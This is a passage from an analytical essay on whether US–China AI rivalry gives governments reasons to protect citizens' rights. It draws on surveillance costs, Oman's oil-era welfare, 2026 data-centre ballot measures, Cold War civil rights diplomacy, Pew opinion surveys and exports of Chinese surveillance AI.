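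That judgement may be going out of date. Bequelin contrasts China's emphasis on using AI across the economy with the American interest in building general intelligence. China's cheap open models should make wide adoption easier, though they don't guarantee it. An executive at the software company Mozilla told Axios that for many routine tasks these models can cost up to 50 times less than the best American ones (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). American firms can download them too, so Chinese models may also speed up AI adoption in a free society.

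If Ding's theory is right, rivalry would still reward governments for providing citizens with public schooling and technical training. A government that wants to win by invention might look after a few thousand brilliant researchers, but one that wants AI in every factory and hospital has to educate millions of people. Rivalry need not reward elections, however, as Japan's early compulsory schooling showed.

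AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could weaken this incentive. Engineers had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can already write much of the software that connects a model to a firm's records and explain to the staff how to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million firms and each needs five skilled people to adopt AI. The government then has to educate five million people, or 500,000 if agents do nine-tenths of the work. Paying 500,000 people $50,000 each to make up for the lack of free speech, as in the earlier example of the experts, would cost $25 billion a year instead of $250 billion.

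Adopting AI may require people's help for longer than this suggests. A nurse knows which hospital records are wrong, and a foreman knows why the official procedure doesn't work. They can help an AI system without being engineers, but they need enough education to notice its mistakes and must feel safe telling a manager about them. Once AI can do their jobs outright, however, a country could spread it without their help by adding more chips, robots and electricity.

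### Which freedoms innovation needs

Freedom of inquiry has the best evidence behind it, but a ruler can grant much of it to AI engineers while denying it to historians, because most work on algorithms and chips does not embarrass him. Medicine is harder to separate from politics. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he warned colleagues about a new illness, even though the country needed that information.

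Innovators also seem to need reasonably secure property, or at least a good chance of keeping what they earn. China's record suggests they can put up with a lot of uncertainty if the rewards are high enough. A state can also limit this security to firms it values, as Beraja and colleagues suggest.

It is much less clear that innovation depends on the right to vote. In part of their analysis, Audretsch and colleagues test whether academic freedom causes innovation by using a country's past level of democracy to predict its academic freedom. This works only if democracy does not affect innovation in any other way, and they admit that research on the question is divided. If voting does help directly, these estimates overstate the effect of academic freedom. They are also unstable, since the estimated effect on patent applications falls from 61% to 25% once the controls are included.

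The case for political voice is stronger when it comes to correcting mistakes. China's leaders had plenty of information about the damage caused by their "zero covid" policy, under which local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 people protested across the country, some holding blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything forbidden. On 7 December, with the economy also under strain, Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. A more accurate system for detecting risky people would not have ended the lockdowns, although Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as an example of a badly set threshold. The leaders needed a reason to change course, and without elections, people had to risk arrest to provide it.

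## Whether rulers still need consent at home

Protests like China's in November 2022 can worry even a government that never faces an election. Such a government still relies on most people to follow most rules without police supervision, and its foreign rivals would gain if people stopped. AI could make obedience much easier to enforce, but it could also help people organise and expose what their rulers do.

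### What willing obedience is worth

People who see their government as legitimate obey it more readily. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) argues that such a government can expect people to volunteer for its army and to pay taxes "quasi-voluntarily", meaning that they choose to pay but know the state may punish those who don't. *Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi and Sacks) adds that legitimacy lets a government spend less on force and monitoring. It suggests that fair and effective government can make people more willing to comply, which in turn helps the government become more effective.

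Taxpayers' consent can save a government a lot of money. For example, a government might tax ten million people $1,000 each and make anyone caught evading the tax pay $5,000. If they care only about money, the government has to check at least one in five of them to make evasion unprofitable. At $200 a check, that costs $400 million, or 4% of the $10 billion they owe. If nearly all of them think the tax is fair, the government needs far fewer checks.

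AI could eliminate most of this saving. If software did each check for $2, the government could check one person in five for $4 million, and it would hardly matter whether people thought the tax was fair. It is harder to check whether a soldier is showing initiative or a nurse is reporting an outbreak honestly, so consent keeps more of its value in such work for as long as people do it.

Consent also makes a government safer. In *The Democratization of Compliance*, a chapter from her 1997 book on conscription and consent, Levi (2009) calls consent less costly and less dangerous than coercion. According to the citation for her Skytte Prize, a leading award in political science, dictatorships that wall people in, watch them or buy them off still can't rule out a revolt.

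A foreign enemy can make discontent at home much more dangerous for a government. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train on his way home to Russia, hoping he would help take Russia out of the First World War. His party seized power that November and made peace with Germany the following March. Germany's plan could work only because millions of Russian soldiers, workers and peasants were already sick of the war. A government with enemies therefore has an extra reason either to keep its people content or to stop discontented people from organising.

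### A watcher for every citizen

Near the end of East Germany, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, gives these figures to show how much labour surveillance used to take. AI could follow every citizen's messages, and perhaps their conversations, and either warn people directly or report them to officials. If a Stasi employee cost $30,000 a year at today's prices, and an AI that read one person's messages cost $20 a year, the AI could watch all 16 million people for $320 million. The employees alone would cost $2.7 billion. (Both prices are guesses.)

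In *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), Feldstein and Joshi report that the use of AI for repression has spread well beyond the few states, led by China, that relied on it in 2021. Security forces can use AI to search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than people could. As running AI models gets cheaper, governments with fewer resources can afford to do the same. Countries' average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and scores rose in some democracies, including the United States and Italy.

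Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big factor in this rise, but the scores can't show how big. The scores cover censorship, disinformation and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance, and governments can shut down the internet without AI.

East Germany did not fall for lack of information either. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting there did not fire. With better surveillance, the government would have learned more about the marchers, but nobody would have been more willing to shoot them. AI would change the outcome of such a confrontation more if it could also do the work of soldiers and police, because a ruler would then depend less on their loyalty. A small group that controlled such AI could also use it to seize power, which is known as an AI-enabled coup.

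Some automated policing needs no weapons. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red Covid health codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Many of these customers had planned to come to the city to protest. The red codes kept them off trains and out of public buildings, so police did not have to arrest them. But this caused a national outcry, and the city punished five officials. Many depositors protested in July anyway, and within days the authorities began repaying those with smaller accounts. The government could easily stop people from traveling, but thousands of depositors were still angry and wanted their money.

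A ruler might prefer to persuade citizens. Page cites an experiment in which about 3,000 people used AI to look into political questions. It improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones about as much as an ordinary internet search did. Page warns that this benefit depends on the AI serving its user, with little central influence over its answers. China's rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese chatbot is unlikely to help its users judge the Party. If such a chatbot made people more loyal, the ruler would get willing obedience without governing any better.

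### Phones, expense claims and elections

The same technology can make rulers easier to hold to account. In 2016 Brazilian activists began using software called Rosie to examine the expenses of members of parliament, Page reports. Rosie flags suspicious claims and publishes them for anyone to check. Feldstein and Joshi point to Hungary, where voters removed a powerful leader after people exposed corruption and found ways to communicate outside the state-controlled media. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones forced their leaders from office.

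These cases are better evidence about phones and social media than about AI. They also depended on conditions that software does not supply. Rosie relies on public expense records, and Hungarians needed an election in which the government would accept defeat. Bangladesh's government cut off the internet for days in July 2024, and its security forces killed hundreds of people. The prime minister fled in August after the army proved unwilling to keep shooting at the crowds.

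AI may therefore strengthen whichever side already has the advantage. A tool that finds corruption is very useful to people who can publish freely and remove their leaders, but where people lack those freedoms, the government can ban the tool, arrest whoever runs it and use similar software to find its readers.

### Why rulers with oil built schools

A ruler may also give people something, even grudgingly, to stop them from revolting. Oman did far better for its people than Equatorial Guinea, but according to Eibl and Hertog, Sultan Said, who ruled when the country discovered oil in the 1960s, had little interest in sharing the money. In 1968 his government planned to spend 75% of its budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schools were dangerous, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

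A rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. It became much more threatening when the rebels set out to take over the whole country and a second group started attacking towns further north. In July 1970 Qaboos overthrew his father, the Sultan, with British help. Oman had 750 schoolchildren in June 1970 and 10,000 by the end of the year. The number of schools grew from 3 to 68 in three years.

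To see whether this happened elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog examined countries where a movement with mass support threatened the regime. They used countries that faced no such threat to estimate what would have happened without it. In oil-rich countries, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after the threat began than estimated without the threat, and access to health care and education became more equal. The effect on primary schooling was mixed. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or where rebels wanted to break away rather than take over the government.

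They argue that the type of threat matters because a ruler can win over people who want a better life more easily than people who want their own country. The threat also has to last. A week-long riot seldom leads to a welfare state, whereas an organised movement can recruit, learn and come back.

Rivalry between states made discontent in a poor province much more dangerous to the Sultan, because neighbouring South Yemen, and at times China and the Soviet Union, supported the Dhofar rebels. But Eibl and Hertog note that a ruler with a strong patron abroad may be able to repress his opponents without winning over anyone at home. A great power that protects such a ruler for the sake of its own rivalry may therefore weaken his reason to look after his people.

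Welfare did not replace repression in Oman, either. In 1975, Qaboos still gave 45% of a much larger budget to defence and security. Comparisons between countries have also linked oil dependence to more violations of people's physical security, though other differences between the countries may contribute to this link.

Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt can lead rulers to provide welfare, but they doubt that AI would leave rulers much reason to fear one. They expect AI to increase a state's *infrastructural power*, the sociologist Michael Mann's term for its ability to carry out its decisions throughout society.

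Drago and Laine also consider welfare won by threats unstable, but Oman's history is evidence against this. Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet his government went on improving health care and schooling for decades. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes last partly because taking them away would give the opposition a cause to rally around. But revolt never became impossible under Qaboos, as it does in the scenario Drago and Laine describe. When protests broke out in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs.

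A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether AI can also deal with foreign interference. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 1,000, and an organised opposition has a 20% chance of overthrowing him if he does nothing. He could cut that risk to 5% by spending 50 on schools and clinics or 80 on repression. The remaining risk is an expected loss of 50, which brings the total to 100 for welfare and 130 for repression, so he builds the schools and clinics.

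If AI lowers the price of repression to 30, its full cost falls to 80, and he represses instead. But the people he represses are still discontented. If a foreign rival arms them and raises the risk to 12%, repression costs him 150 and welfare becomes the better choice again, as long as the rival can't easily recruit contented people. Rivalry would then still give him a reason to provide welfare, unless AI made the rival's agents as easy to catch as everyone else.

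### Foreign enemies as a reason for fewer rights

Rulers have often used a foreign threat to justify taking rights away. The United States imprisoned the socialist leader Eugene Debs for a speech against World War I, and it interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during World War II.

Statistical research suggests that such cases are part of a pattern. The political scientists Steven Poe, Neal Tate and Linda Camp Keith compared countries between 1976 and 1993 and found more torture, killing and political imprisonment in those at war, even after allowing for differences in democracy, population and wealth. International war had a smaller effect than civil war. Lee Epstein and colleagues found that the US Supreme Court sided less often with people claiming civil rights and liberties in wartime, mainly in cases unrelated to the war.

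The contest over AI is a different kind of threat, because it does not put American territory at risk and the two countries are not at war. These studies are therefore better evidence of what might happen if the rivalry turned violent than of its current effects. But politicians have already cited the rivalry as a reason to investigate people who oppose data centres.

In June 2026, Republicans on a House committee claimed to have "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly behind the opposition to data centres (Scott 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). Republicans also asked the FBI to investigate (Collins 2026, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*). In September, two senior House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to look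 into nonprofits that they accused China of exploiting (Nomani and Mizell 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

The evidence for a large Chinese role is weak. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that technology millionaires who made the claim offered little direct evidence. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports, which described some ineffective networks of fake accounts, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe American groups. Those groups may have helped block data centres in one or two places.

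That can hardly explain the change in public opinion. Masley cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby. By May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favour.

A government has good reason to look for secret foreign funding, and asking for an investigation does not ban protest. But a small environmental group may keep quiet if it thinks it could lose its tax exemption or have to explain itself to the FBI. Rivalry with China gave these politicians an argument for treating ordinary complaints about electricity bills as a national security matter.

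### Forty-one local votes

The argument did not frighten voters much. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that citizens, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures.

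AI companies need land, electricity and permission to build, even if they don't need these people as workers. Americans can refuse to provide these, as taxpayers and soldiers could once refuse to pay or fight for their rulers. Opponents blocked at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to The Week's *The data center backlash*, though some of that investment may have gone elsewhere.

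The votes mostly decide where companies can build data centers. A company that loses in one Ohio town can try another town, another state or Abu Dhabi. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters backed a rule by about two to one that requires their approval before the city gives tax breaks to large projects. But the rule came too late to affect a $15 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*.

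State governments and companies can also challenge local decisions. West Virginia reduced local control over data centres in 2025, and developers have sued a township in Michigan and a county in North Carolina over their zoning decisions, according to Fortune (2026). But Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that few states will overrule their towns to allow something so unpopular.

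A local veto over a data centre can be worth a lot to the people who hold it. A company that would lose $500 million from a year's delay could offer each of a town's 10,000 residents $10,000 and still save $400 million. The residents would gain from such a deal, but an office worker in another state whose job the data centre helps to automate would get nothing.

Elections for higher office give voters more influence over policy. For the first time since 1996, Democrats in Georgia won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies. Data centres' effect on bills was a major issue in the campaign. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) also reports that the next governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data centre construction. A group of political organisations backed by the AI industry spent millions on the elections,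 with little success.

Democrats also won both houses of Congress. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites an analysis that found the strongest supporters of faster data-centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But voters had many other complaints, and if most of those politicians were Republicans, they might have lost anyway.

So far, voters have gained leverage over where data centres are built and perhaps over who pays for their electricity, but not yet much over what companies and governments do with AI. The main concerns listed in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) are electricity costs, local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure. Still, a politician who has seen colleagues lose their seats over electricity bills may be more careful about jobs or surveillance.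 Data centres in the Emirates do not face this kind of pressure from voters.

### Chinese workers replaced by AI

Chinese workers cannot vote out the officials who promote automation, but some have successfully challenged their dismissals. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in August 2026 that a court in Hangzhou had ruled against an employer who dismissed someone after automating the job. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a man who collected map data lost his job when his employer automated the work. Chinese law allows a dismissal when circumstances have changed so much that the employer can no longer carry out the contract. The arbitrators in his case decided that this rule did not apply because the company had chosen to adopt AI.

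These decisions make automation more expensive without preventing it. Severance pay in China is normally one month's wages for each year of service, and an employer who dismisses someone unlawfully usually owes double. A worker with ten years' service who earns 20,000 yuan a month would get 400,000 yuan instead of 200,000. If software saved the company his whole wage of 240,000 yuan a year, it would recover the extra cost in ten months. (He could ask for his job back instead, but he may not want to return.)

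Meanwhile, China's government is encouraging companies to use AI. A plan from August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, describes workers as vulnerable because the country's top leaders are promoting AI while the economy is weak.

Fear of unrest is a plausible reason for protecting these workers. The Chinese government is sensitive about jobs. In August 2023, after youth unemployment reached a record 21.3%, it stopped publishing the figure for several months. But the judges may just have applied the law, which dates from 2007 and was not written with AI in mind. Publicising the Beijing case is better evidence of what officials want, since publicised cases show other arbitrators and employers how to behave.

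Protecting workers individually also suits a government that fears organised opposition. A dismissed worker in China can make a claim against her employer, but she cannot join an independent union, because the government bans them. If thousands of workers each pursue their own case, they may get some money without ever meeting. Eibl and Hertog, writing about oil states, expect lasting pressure on rulers to come from organised movements rather than brief protests. Their argument suggests why Beijing might want to keep workers' cases separate.

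A new law would reveal more about the government's intentions than these cases do. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive AI legislation (Zhang, 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases*). If the government were seriously worried about displaced workers, it could use that law to make companies retrain them or pay into a fund for them, though this would slow the AI adoption it wants.

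## Whether a good rights record wins allies, customers and admirers

A government that can contain discontent at home may still want the good opinion of foreigners, who don't have to obey it. The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" for a state's ability to get what it wants because others admire or trust it. A state with soft power may find it easier to get military bases, votes at the United Nations and buyers for its technology. If foreigners think less of a state when it jails critics or lets the police beat people, these abuses reduce its influence, and a rival may gain the influence it loses.

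The wish for foreign goodwill protects citizens only if foreigners find out about the abuse, care enough to act, and have another ally or supplier to turn to. The ruler also has to want their goodwill more than whatever he gains from the abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 foreign customers each spend $10 million a year on a country's AI. If 60 of them hear about a crackdown, half of those object, and a third of the objectors can easily switch, then ten customers leave and the country loses $100 million a year. A ruler will accept that loss if he thinks the crackdown kept him in power.

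The rival's conduct matters too. A customer who leaves over rights abuses needs a supplier with a better record, and few countries can supply advanced AI. So if the better-behaved of two great powers starts mistreating its people, the other loses less by mistreating its own.

But this incentive can protect people even if they aren't useful to their government. In the game of exit and voice, a government gives way because it values the citizen's cooperation, whereas here it values the cooperation of foreigners who are watching. An old woman with no job, savings or passport could benefit, as long as foreigners hear about her. The incentive would therefore survive labour-replacing AI, at least at first. AI might weaken it later, because foreign opinion counts mainly when foreign governments listen to their voters or foreign consumers have money to spend. If those governments no longer needed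 their own people, a great power could concentrate on impressing whoever controlled the ports, minerals and data centres.

### Segregation and the Cold War

American civil rights are the best-documented case. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruled in May 1954 that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The US government was not a party to the case, but in December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black families. The brief quoted a letter from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who wrote that racial discrimination had increasingly damaged US foreign relations over the previous six years. He said that Soviet spokesmen constantly used it against the United States, and that people in friendly countries were calling the country hypocritical and found segregated schools especially hard to understand.

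The legal historian Mary Dudziak, who did much to establish the connection between civil rights and the Cold War, writes in *Brown as a Cold War Case* (2004) that harm to foreign relations was the only reason the Justice Department gave for taking part in the case. This is slightly too strong, because the department's brief begins with the federal government's duty to protect constitutional rights. But when the department explained its interest in the case, it was worried about opinion in places like India and West Africa, and it did not mention any workers or soldiers the country was losing through bad schools.

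The government could have tried to satisfy foreigners with less reform, by protecting only foreign visitors from discrimination. The brief quotes a presidential committee's finding that hotels and restaurants in Washington often turned away dark-skinned foreign officials, then served them after learning that they weren't American. This crude form of selective protection did not solve the problem, because newspapers abroad also reported how Americans treated each other.

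They reported the *Brown* decision just as eagerly. Every daily newspaper in India put it on the front page, and an editorial in Lagos called it especially significant for Africans. The Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, announced the ruling to the world at once, and American officials planned to send a film of Black and white pupils going to school together to 90 countries for screening. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* dismissed the decision as propaganda and pointed out that the Court had put off enforcing it.

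Walter White, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), wrote to American ambassadors in at least 13 countries to ask how people there had reacted to the NAACP's victory. Evidence that the victory had helped American diplomacy gave the NAACP an argument for further reform and some defence against the charge that it was subversive.

Dudziak has strong evidence of the government's motives but weaker evidence of the Court's. When Justice William O. Douglas visited India, the first question people asked him was why America tolerated lynching, and he came home convinced that race affected India's relations with the United States. Chief Justice Earl Warren said a few months after the ruling that the American system was on trial abroad as well as at home. So the justices knew about the problem, but the Court's opinion did not mention foreign relations, and nothing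 Dudziak cites proves that concern about them changed a vote.

### How little was enough

Foreign pressure had much less effect in the schools. In 1955 the Supreme Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which let most of them delay. Two years later, President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend Central High School, and the foreign press praised him. Arkansas then adopted a complicated "pupil placement" law, similar to those in other southern states, that gave officials wide discretion over which children could change schools. The Court upheld such laws, but foreign newspapers that had covered Little Rock in detail did not report the decision. In the 1963–64 school year, little more than 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

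Dudziak (1997) argues in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* that an image of constitutional equality was enough to meet the needs of the Cold War. Foreigners could easily understand a Supreme Court ruling or a photograph of soldiers escorting students, but few would read an Arkansas statute. A government that wants to impress foreigners will do most about the abuses they can see.

A government that wants admirers abroad may try to stop them from hearing about its abuses. In 1950 the State Department cancelled the passport of the Black singer Paul Robeson, partly because he criticised American racism when he was abroad. He didn't get it back until 1958. The historian Mary Dudziak concludes that the Cold War gave the civil rights movement leverage as long as campaigners kept within narrow limits, and that anti-communist accusations ruined the lives of some who went beyond them.

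Segregationists also used the Cold War to argue their case. They called integration a product of communist-style central government, and said that racial equality would cause exactly the discord the Soviets wanted. Briker and Driver, in *Brown and Red*, argue that many segregationists sincerely believed this, and that these arguments helped turn a regional cause into a national one. Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave Americans arguments both for and against civil rights, so it can't by itself explain why the civil rights campaigners won.

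### What damaged America's image more

The United States Information Agency, which ran the government's publicity abroad, surveyed foreign opinion after Little Rock and found that people everywhere disapproved of how America treated Black citizens, even in Norway, West Germany and Britain. But *Race Relations in the United States and American Cultural and Informational Programs* (Heger, 1999) reports that even those who judged American race relations harshly usually had a high opinion of the country and its foreign policy. Many thought the federal government was doing a good job of fighting discrimination.

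The agency worked hard to encourage that belief, particularly in Ghana, where the official press regularly attacked American racism. The agency's staff didn't deny that segregation and racial violence existed. They put on exhibitions about Black Americans' progress and invited visitors such as Flemmie Kittrell, a professor at Howard University, who told Ghanaian audiences that equality was still some way off. In a 1963 study of African students in the United States, about 80% thought Black Americans were badly off, but 70% of those thought things were improving.

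It is hard to tell from the surveys how much reform was rewarded. Racism may never have reduced foreign goodwill toward the United States much, or its effect may have been small because foreigners could see Washington acting against it. Soviet coverage of the 1964 Civil Rights Act partly fits the second explanation. Rowan (1964), in *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, told President Johnson that when the Senate passed the bill, the Soviet media occasionally conceded "a certain success" for Black Americans but kept reporting racial violence.

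American foreign policy seems to have done more harm. In a later note to Johnson, *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency*, Marks reported that people abroad widely admired the president's work on civil rights, but that his image suffered when his actions seemed to threaten world peace or another country's sovereignty. Marks also reported that Vietnam and the Dominican Republic were lowering opinion of American foreign policy. The United States Information Agency's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment* (1970) linked large losses of confidence in the United States to disapproval of its actions in Cambodia.

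Even so, the State Department believed that segregation was losing the country friends, and this belief gave the campaigners leverage. Concern about reputation can influence a government even if the government overestimates how much its reputation matters.

### Opinion of the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China now compete for foreign opinion much as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Between February and May 2026, the Pew Research Center interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries. It asked whether they had a favourable opinion of each country, whether they trusted its leader to do the right thing in world affairs, and whether its government respected its people's personal freedoms. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver et al., 2026) gives medians for the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since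 2023.

| Median across 20 countries | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable opinion of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

An American lead of 26 points has become a Chinese lead of 10. America's rating fell by 22 points and China's rose by 14, which supports the view in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?* (Huang, 2026) that the United States has declined more than China has surged. In the full set of 36 countries, people preferred China in 25 and the United States in six. A year earlier, the United States was ahead in eight of 24 countries, according to AP's *Global views of China and Xi improve*. *Poll* (2026), in *The Diplomat*, describes a separate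 survey of 85 countries in which China also had the better image.

The United States still led China on perceived respect for freedom, with a median of 39% of people saying the American government respected its people's freedoms, compared with 26% for the Chinese government. If foreigners' goodwill depended mainly on how a government treated its own people, China should have trailed the United States in goodwill too.

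### Freedom, tariffs and war

The recovery in foreign opinion of China is the clearest evidence that a country can win admirers without expanding rights. The American organisation Freedom House gave China 9 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in every annual report from 2021 to 2025. Foreigners knew that China restricted freedoms, at least in rich countries. In Canada, favourable opinion of China rose from 14% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, but only 13% of Canadians said China respected personal freedoms. At least 31% of Canadians therefore liked China without believing that it respected those freedoms.

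In *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*, by Silver, Schulman and colleagues (2026), 43% of Singaporeans and 45% of Filipinos said China respected its people's freedoms, but 73% of Singaporeans had a favourable opinion of China and only 40% of Filipinos did. Chinese ships have repeatedly rammed Philippine vessels or fired water cannon at them in disputed waters, which seems a much likelier reason for the gap than views of China's rights record.

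Poorer countries tended to see China more favourably. The correlation with income per head was −0.5, so income can account for about a quarter of the variation between countries. People in rich democracies may care more about rights or be more inclined to see China as a competitor. In several poorer countries, people also believed China treated its citizens well. In Mexico, 35% said China respected personal freedoms, while 20% said the United States did. People may believe a country respects freedoms partly because they already like it.

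Rights may have contributed more to the fall in America's reputation. The share of Swedes who said the United States respected personal freedoms dropped from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026, and most other countries with figures for both years had large drops too. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that this measure also fell in some countries in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures. But Snowden disclosed spying on foreigners as well as on Americans, so Germans and Brazilians had reason to be angry about being spied on themselves.

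President Trump's handling of trade and war drew more disapproval than his handling of any other issue Pew asked about. Median disapproval was 77% for tariffs, 76% for Gaza and 74% for Iran, compared with 65% for immigration, the listed issue closest to how the government treats people inside the United States. Views of the United States worsened in some countries as the war with Iran went on during the survey. In Canada, which had faced American tariffs and talk of annexation, the share who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 35%.

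People who dislike a president may disapprove of everything he does, so these answers can't establish what caused the decline. Views on trade don't fully explain opinion of the United States either. Only 11% of Mexicans approved of Trump's handling of tariffs, yet favourable opinion of the United States in Mexico rose from 29% to 40% in a year. Still, the general pattern resembles what the USIA found in the 1960s. Foreigners notice how a great power treats its own people, but they seem to react more strongly to how it treats them and other countries. A Chinese leader looking at these figures could reasonably conclude that staying out of a war had done more for his country's image than releasing dissidents would.

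Dislike of a country does not always stop people from doing business with it. China is Japan's largest trading partner, though only 11% of Japanese adults had a favourable opinion of China.

### Banning DeepSeek and downloading Qwen

People might be pickier about AI than about shoes, because they may type their medical problems or company secrets into it. A test came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Italy's data-protection authority blocked it within days, after the company failed to explain properly what it did with users' data. Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices on security grounds. South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads in February and found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent.

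These governments cited risks to their citizens' data and their own secrets, not the treatment of people in China. DeepSeek returned to South Korean app stores in April after changing its privacy policy, a change that did not improve the treatment of prisoners in China.

European governments have similar worries about American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom Washington had put under sanctions, lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. Europeans who want to replace American suppliers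 are thinking about what Washington could do to Europe, so better treatment of Americans would not reassure them much.

Many customers use Chinese AI anyway. A bank in Frankfurt can run an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers, so no data needs to go to China. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for a model designed for South-East Asian languages, and the head of Airbnb said his company relied on Qwen heavily because it was good, fast and cheap. Some customers object to the political censorship built into Chinese models, but they can retrain open-weight models themselves. The American company Perplexity did this with a DeepSeek model so that it would answer questions about subjects that Beijing censors.

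Most of what customers want from a foreign AI supplier can therefore be had without any change in how its government treats people.

| What worries the customer | What would reassure the customer | Whether it helps people in the seller's country |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government may read the data | Running the model on the customer's own machines | No |
| The supplier may cut off the service | A copy of the model or a second supplier | No |
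| The model gives censored answers | Retraining it | Hardly, if they can't use the new version |
| No court can stop the seller's government from seizing data | Independent courts | Yes, if they can use those courts too |
| The seller's government mistreats its people | Better treatment, or better concealment | Only if the treatment really improves |

Courts offer the best chance of protecting both customers and citizens. A Chinese company can't credibly promise to refuse the security services, because Chinese law requires organisations to help with intelligence work and no independent judge can intervene. If China wanted foreigners to trust its cloud companies with their secrets, it would have a commercial reason to put legal limits on its police.

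A government that wants foreign customers could, however, limit its surveillance powers for foreigners only. After the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance, President Biden issued an order in 2022 that set new limits on electronic spying, some of which apply to everyone. He also had a new data-protection court set up to hear complaints from people in approved foreign countries, but Americans can't take their complaints there.

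### Rulers who want to watch their people

A supplier's experience of watching its own population may appeal to some customers. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) examined international sales of facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. They gathered deals from a think tank's bibliography, company websites and news reports, and had people check each one. They found 1,636 deals, including 250 by Chinese exporters and 215 by American ones. They compared this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products, because some countries buy more technology from each other in general.

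China sold surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, it was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to such a country than to a mature democracy. American sales had no clear bias of this kind. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern. Neither did the restrictions that IBM, Microsoft and Google placed on their own sales, since China already had a smaller bias before the first of these, in 2018.

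Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when their unrest was much higher (by one standard deviation). The estimate is imprecise, and its simplest version falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But Beraja and colleagues found no similar rise in imports of American surveillance AI or other Chinese technology, or in purchases by mature democracies. Imports of Chinese weapons did follow a similar pattern.

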